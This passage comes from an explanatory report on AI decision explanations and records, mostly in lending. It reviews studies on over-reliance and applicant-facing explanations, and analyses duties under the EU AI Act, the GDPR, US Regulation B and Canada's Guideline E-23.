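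In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. There was no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, but they also did not measurably reduce how often people rejected wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a worse result. Participants relied more on the AI when it gave written explanations, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not change.

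*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 new inventions. Some worked alone, some saw AI recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. The reasons increased reliance on the AI instead of strengthening the evaluators' own judgement. Fluent written justifications for an AI agent's lending recommendations would probably have a similar effect on busy loan officers.

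Explanations can also distract people. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 156 counsellors at six job centres in an EU country. All the counsellors saw a model's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, and those at three of the centres also saw six features chosen by SHAP. The counsellors who saw the features made worse decisions when one of them contradicted what they already believed. Wan and colleagues think the contradiction drew attention away from the rest of the file. But they randomised whole centres, and with only six, differences between the centres could have affected the results.

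The medical evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Of the 13 that tested how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. In two others, clinicians appropriately trusted the AI less when it explained a wrong answer. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

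*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports more favourable results, with better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But many of these studies compared doctors before and after they received AI help, so the AI's prediction, rather than the explanation, may have caused some of the improvement.

Over-reliance can be severe even without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures may not apply to hospitals.

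### Making people check

Explanations are more useful when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. "Late payment in January", with a link to the entry in the bureau report, would meet this condition because a loan officer can compare it with a bank statement in a minute. An officer shown only "+15 for a late payment" has no independent way to work out whether 15 is right.

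Another approach is cognitive forcing, which interrupts automatic acceptance of a recommendation, for example by hiding it until the officer has made a provisional decision. In some experiments, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did, but *AI Watchdog* also cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk assessments in which three versions failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating. A lender that adopted one would have to resist pressure from its staff to switch it off.

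Urging people to question an AI's recommendations may also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and colleagues, loan officers who were urged to do so made more accurate and fairer decisions, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). People can also benefit from a prediction without an elaborate explanation. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection in which hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21% when social workers had access to an algorithm. The paper leaves better explanations to future research.

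Loan officers also need a reason to read explanations. In the experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants overrode it more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. If a lender pays its officers this way, they could avoid reading its attribution logs, even if the logs are accurate.

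### What applicants can do with an explanation

Applicants know things that loan officers don't, such as whether they really paid late. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested how well different explanations help people in that position. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 adults to imagine that they were applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions. Three of the five were wrongful refusals. Each participant saw one of four explanations:

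| | All available data | Features that counted | Both combined | Both, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted reliance on a single feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted that a relevant feature was ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

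The first row supports the case for both records and reason codes. Nearly everyone noticed when the algorithm had counted a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have, an error much like the stranger's late payment.

Participants did worse when the data were right but the algorithm's logic was poor. In one case, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of a single feature. Participants who saw the exact rule were the least likely to object. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense. This finding raises doubts about the argument that a readable formula lets applicants judge a decision for themselves.

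The trial also shows why a lender shouldn't judge its letters by asking customers whether they like them. Participants who saw which features counted were more confident and better at naming the most important one (85% compared with 67%), but worse at judging the decisions. However, the applicants were imaginary, and because every group received some explanation, the trial cannot show whether an explanation is better than none. It ended once people had chosen to challenge a decision, so it did not measure whether a lender would have changed the decision.

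The evidence on correcting the underlying data is better. In a 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with an expert's help and disputed what looked wrong. About one in five got a correction to at least one report, 13% saw a credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. They had the full report and someone to explain it, so an applicant with only a short refusal letter would probably do less well.

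Counterfactuals are meant to help applicants improve their position as well as contest mistakes. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants imagined they were loan applicants and rated how useful counterfactuals and two other types of explanation would be for changing the result. These ratings measure how useful the advice seems. To find out whether it works, researchers would have to follow refused applicants until they reapplied.

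The lender may change its model or threshold before an applicant reapplies. In the loan example, waiting until the late payment is more than a year old would lower the score to 40, just low enough for approval. If the lender cuts the threshold to 35 in the meantime, an applicant who waited is refused again, while one who paid down the cards still gets the loan.

In 2020, Kaivalya Rawal and colleagues found that retraining a model on changed data often invalidates earlier advice on what applicants could change to get approved. In 2025, Giovanni De Toni and colleagues showed that even methods designed to give robust advice can fail as circumstances change. A lender could recommend only changes that would clear the approval threshold by a wide margin, but some applicants would then do more than they needed to. It could also promise to honour its advice for six months, but it would then bear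 the risk of lending to any applicants its newer model rated as likely to default.

### When records settled an inquiry, and when they did not

The evidence on records and investigations comes mostly from individual cases, which show what a record can make possible but not how often inquiries succeed.

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's stored data to reconstruct what the software had done. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber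 had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to reduce false alarms.

The recorded data showed that Uber's car had detected something in the road and handled it badly, which a list of who was in control at each moment could not have shown. Whether a car detected a hazard and mishandled it is the kind of question that remains open about Waymo's cars in the closed freeway lanes. Investigators did not need to know why Uber's software chose each label, but they did need to know how Uber had designed the system to respond to those labels, which they could not have learned from the data alone. Video from inside the car also showed that the safety driver had been looking down, and the board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause.

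Teachers in Houston had no comparable record. Their school district evaluated them using scores calculated by the software company SAS, and a low score could contribute to a dismissal. SAS kept its formulas and code secret, the district did not check the results, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' lawsuit proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, but the teachers never learned whether their own scores were right.

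Records can also go unused. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches after its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. Fujitsu, which operated Horizon, held detailed transaction data that might have shown whether the shortfalls were real, but in many cases the Post Office did not obtain the data or give it to the defence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, citing the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose evidence. Several of those people had already served prison sentences.

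## What do the laws demand, and can the measures supply it?

A law can require an organisation to keep evidence like Fujitsu's transaction data and to give people reasons for its decisions. The European Union and the United States both do this for lending. The EU regulates the system and its logs as well as the explanation, while US law focuses on the letter sent to refused applicants.

### Logs and a stop button in the EU's AI Act

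The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, but not those that detect financial fraud. Medical devices come under a different annex, and vehicles mostly stay under their own rules. A scorecard that staff wrote entirely by hand may not count as an AI system.

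Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor how it performs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and none for credit scoring. The European Commission has asked standards bodies to supply the detail, but on logging it asks only that they cover everything in Article 12.

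A lender might therefore comply with a log that recorded enough to monitor the system but too little to reconstruct the refusal. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. But a lender that deleted its logs after six months would lose the link between each loan and the model version long before it knew which borrowers had defaulted.

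Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and bring it to a safe stop with a "stop" button or something similar. This control is manual, and the article does not require the system to check whether an applicant's file resembles the training data. Article 15 comes closer, since it requires robustness and mentions fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk, but this depends on someone noticing the risk.

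These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. It also exempts systems already in use on the new date until their design changes significantly. A lender that never redesigned its model could therefore remain exempt from the logging duty indefinitely, although it is unclear whether regular retraining would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

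### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

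The lender would have to tell the refused applicant at least that the score determined the outcome and that no officer took part. It is less clear whether the lender would have to explain why the score was 55. Mahale thinks neither part of the right extends to how the system produced its output.

Mahale also argues that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, although nobody has to keep the logs that could support an explanation until 16 months later. Mahale reasons that the Act's general starting date applies because the 2026 regulation postponed only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III but does not discuss Article 86.

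The text contains two obstacles to this reading. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Mahale could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, but the annex itself refers back to Article 6(2). Second, the postponed rules include the exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, so on Mahale's reading Article 86 would cover more systems now than it will after December 2027, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

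The exemption for existing systems is a bigger obstacle. The amended Article 111(2) applies "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, to operators of earlier high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly on or after the new date. "Operators" includes deployers. Every system in use today counts as an earlier system, so on a literal reading Article 86 does not yet bind any lender. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the regulation's explanation of it mostly concerns product requirements and certification. Mahale is probably right about the date on which Article 86 formally began to apply, but an applicant who relied on the article today would have a weak case.

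The EU's Court of Justice has received questions about Article 86, but the cases may not settle this. A Sofia court asked whether the article entitles a customer to know how a mobile phone company's automated system generated its invoices (*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, EUR-Lex, 2025), but phone bills are not on the Annex III list. Another reference concerns whether it is enough that an expert has verified the system's result, according to EU Law Radar. Adam Leon Smith wrote in May 2026, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. The Court rejected a later reference between the same Bulgarian parties because it contained too little information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, Court of Justice, 2026).

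The date matters less for lending than for other uses. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the same right, and two other EU laws already require explanations of automated credit decisions.

### What a credit scorer had to explain in Austria

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Information she later obtained from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that her credit was particularly good.

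The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the refused loan applicant, such an explanation could be "without the late payment, you would have got the loan".

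Dun & Bradstreet had objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally excluded access if it would endanger a trade secret.

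The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose would let a judge check that the secret formula is the one the company used.

The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an officer approve every refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court made this harder by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the Court has also been asked whether refusing "buy now, pay later" on the basis of a credit score counts as such a decision.

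The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026, reaches further. If a lender's assessment is even partly automated, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of it, give their own view and have a person review the decision. An applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's late payment would probably get more from that review than from any explanation of the score.

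### Principal reasons in American law

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give its reasons or explain how to request them. The stated reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

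Under the official commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reason for its decision, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. It is not enough for the lender to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

But the commentary accepts more than one way of finding the reasons, and these can produce different letters. In the loan example, the applicants who only just pass all score 40, with high utilisation, a short file and no late payment. If the lender compares the refused applicant with them, it will name only the late payment. The lender could instead use the average of all applicants, of whom 30% have high utilisation and 20% have paid late. The refused applicant is then 20 − 6 = 14 points worse than average on utilisation and 15 − 3 = 12 points worse on late payments, even before the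 lender divides the interaction points. The letter would name both, with utilisation first. Both letters seem lawful, but the applicant would learn only from the second that paying down the cards might help.

The CFPB issued two circulars about applying these rules to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In the second, it said that picking reasons from the sample checklist in Regulation B does not excuse a lender if none of them accurately identifies why it refused the applicant (CFPB, 2023).

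In May 2025, the CFPB's new leadership withdrew both circulars in a notice titled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists them among the 67 withdrawn documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still showed them as withdrawn in April 2026.

The withdrawal did not change what lenders must do. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Regulation B has never contained an exception for opaque models. The law firm Venable also warns that state regulators and courts may continue to use positions from the withdrawn documents.

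The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, effective July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could break the rules if it disadvantaged a protected group. Lenders now have less reason to collect the data that would reveal such disadvantages. The Federal Reserve has nevertheless warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

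PYMNTS also notes that an applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained a record such as a rental history. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report must name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender got the history directly from a landlord, the applicant must ask in writing what kind of information it was, and is less likely to discover the stranger's late payment.

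Regulation B also requires lenders to keep, for 25 months, the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the reasons they gave for their decision. This duty is more specific than the AI Act's logging duty, and the retention period is over four times the Act's minimum. However, Regulation B does not expressly mention the model version or the threshold, and applicants have up to five years to sue, which is longer than lenders must keep the records.

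### Canada's rules for banks' models

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, focuses on models rather than individual decisions. Its Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027 and covers all kinds of models, including machine learning, at federally regulated banks and insurers. The guideline expects a bank to keep an inventory of its models, rate each one by risk, and have it reviewed and monitored from design to retirement.

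This approach could catch a problem that individual explanations miss. A reviewer might ask whether the bank had tested its model on people with no borrowing history. Neither a refusal letter nor a log of the newcomer's approved loan would prompt anyone to ask that. But a bank could follow the guideline carefully and still tell a refused applicant nothing, because the guideline gives applicants no rights. Those have to come from other laws, such as Quebec's privacy law, which lets people ask a business for the data and the principal factors behind a fully automated decision.

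### Which measure meets which duty

| Duty | What would meet it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: logs | Decision record | The log may hold too little to rebuild a decision |
| AI Act, Article 14: oversight and a means to stop | Stop control and a fallback | Staff may not notice that they should use it |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Decision record, perhaps with reasons | The deployer may not know how the score arose |
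| GDPR: logic of an automated decision | Decision record and re-runs with changed data | A trade-secret claim may delay the answer |
| Regulation B: keep application data | Decision record | The model version may be missing |
| Regulation B: principal reasons | Attributions, or the points in a readable model | The reasons depend on the comparison group |
| Guideline E-23: manage model risk | Tests, monitoring and power to suspend a model | Applicants learn nothing |

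None of these laws specifically requires an attribution log. Regulation B comes closest, because a lender with a complex model needs some way to rank the factors behind a decision.

Regulation B's categories don't fit an agent well. Under the commentary, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be factors that the system scored, if it uses a scoring system, or factors that the person deciding actually reviewed, if it uses a judgmental one. A language model that reads a file and recommends a refusal seems to count as judgmental, but no person reviewed anything. Re-running the agent with one fact changed would give the lender better grounds for the refusal letter than copying the agent's written reasoning.

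Lending laws do even less to require automatic halts. A lender could meet every requirement in the table and still approve the newcomer with an empty credit file, unless a reviewer insisted on a check. The UN driving rules are stricter because a car that leaves its operational design domain can injure someone within seconds.

Complying with one duty can also make another harder to meet. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. A provider could add written reasons to help with interpretation, but in several experiments such reasons made people accept more wrong outputs.

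### When the deployer has to explain someone else's model

Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer, which may have bought the system and know little about how it works. The provider knows more but, as Mahale observes, has no duty to the applicant under this article. Article 13 should help because it requires providers to supply instructions for interpreting the output and collecting the logs, but this requirement has been postponed to December 2027.

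How much a lender can explain without the provider's help depends on its access to the model. Suppose it rents the loan model and cannot see the formula, but can submit any values of u, d and t and get back a score. With eight queries it can reconstruct the whole table, work out attributions and find what would have changed the outcome. But suppose the provider takes in the raw bureau report, computes hundreds of features and returns only "55". The lender could try editing the report, but it might not know which entries the model used. If the provider has since replaced version 7 with version 8, the lender cannot reproduce the original score.

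The contract therefore matters as much as the software. A lender would want the provider to return the feature values and reason codes with each score, and to keep old versions of the model available for as long as an applicant can sue. This is not unusual in credit, where FICO already supplies reason codes with its scores. American lenders have a strong motive to insist on these terms, because Regulation B holds them responsible for the reasons they give applicants, no matter who built the model.

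Under the GDPR, the applicant may be able to demand an explanation from the company that produced the score instead of from the lender. After the SCHUFA judgment, the scoring company can be the one that made the automated decision, and the Austrian customer demanded her explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, not from the phone company. This puts the duty to explain on the company that has the evidence. It works less well when the score is only one of several factors the lender considered, because the scoring company cannot explain the others.

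Article 25 of the AI Act may help when several companies each hold part of an agent's log. It will require the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's 2026 regulation made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. The requirement does not cover the provider's contract with the lender, so the lender still has to negotiate its own access.
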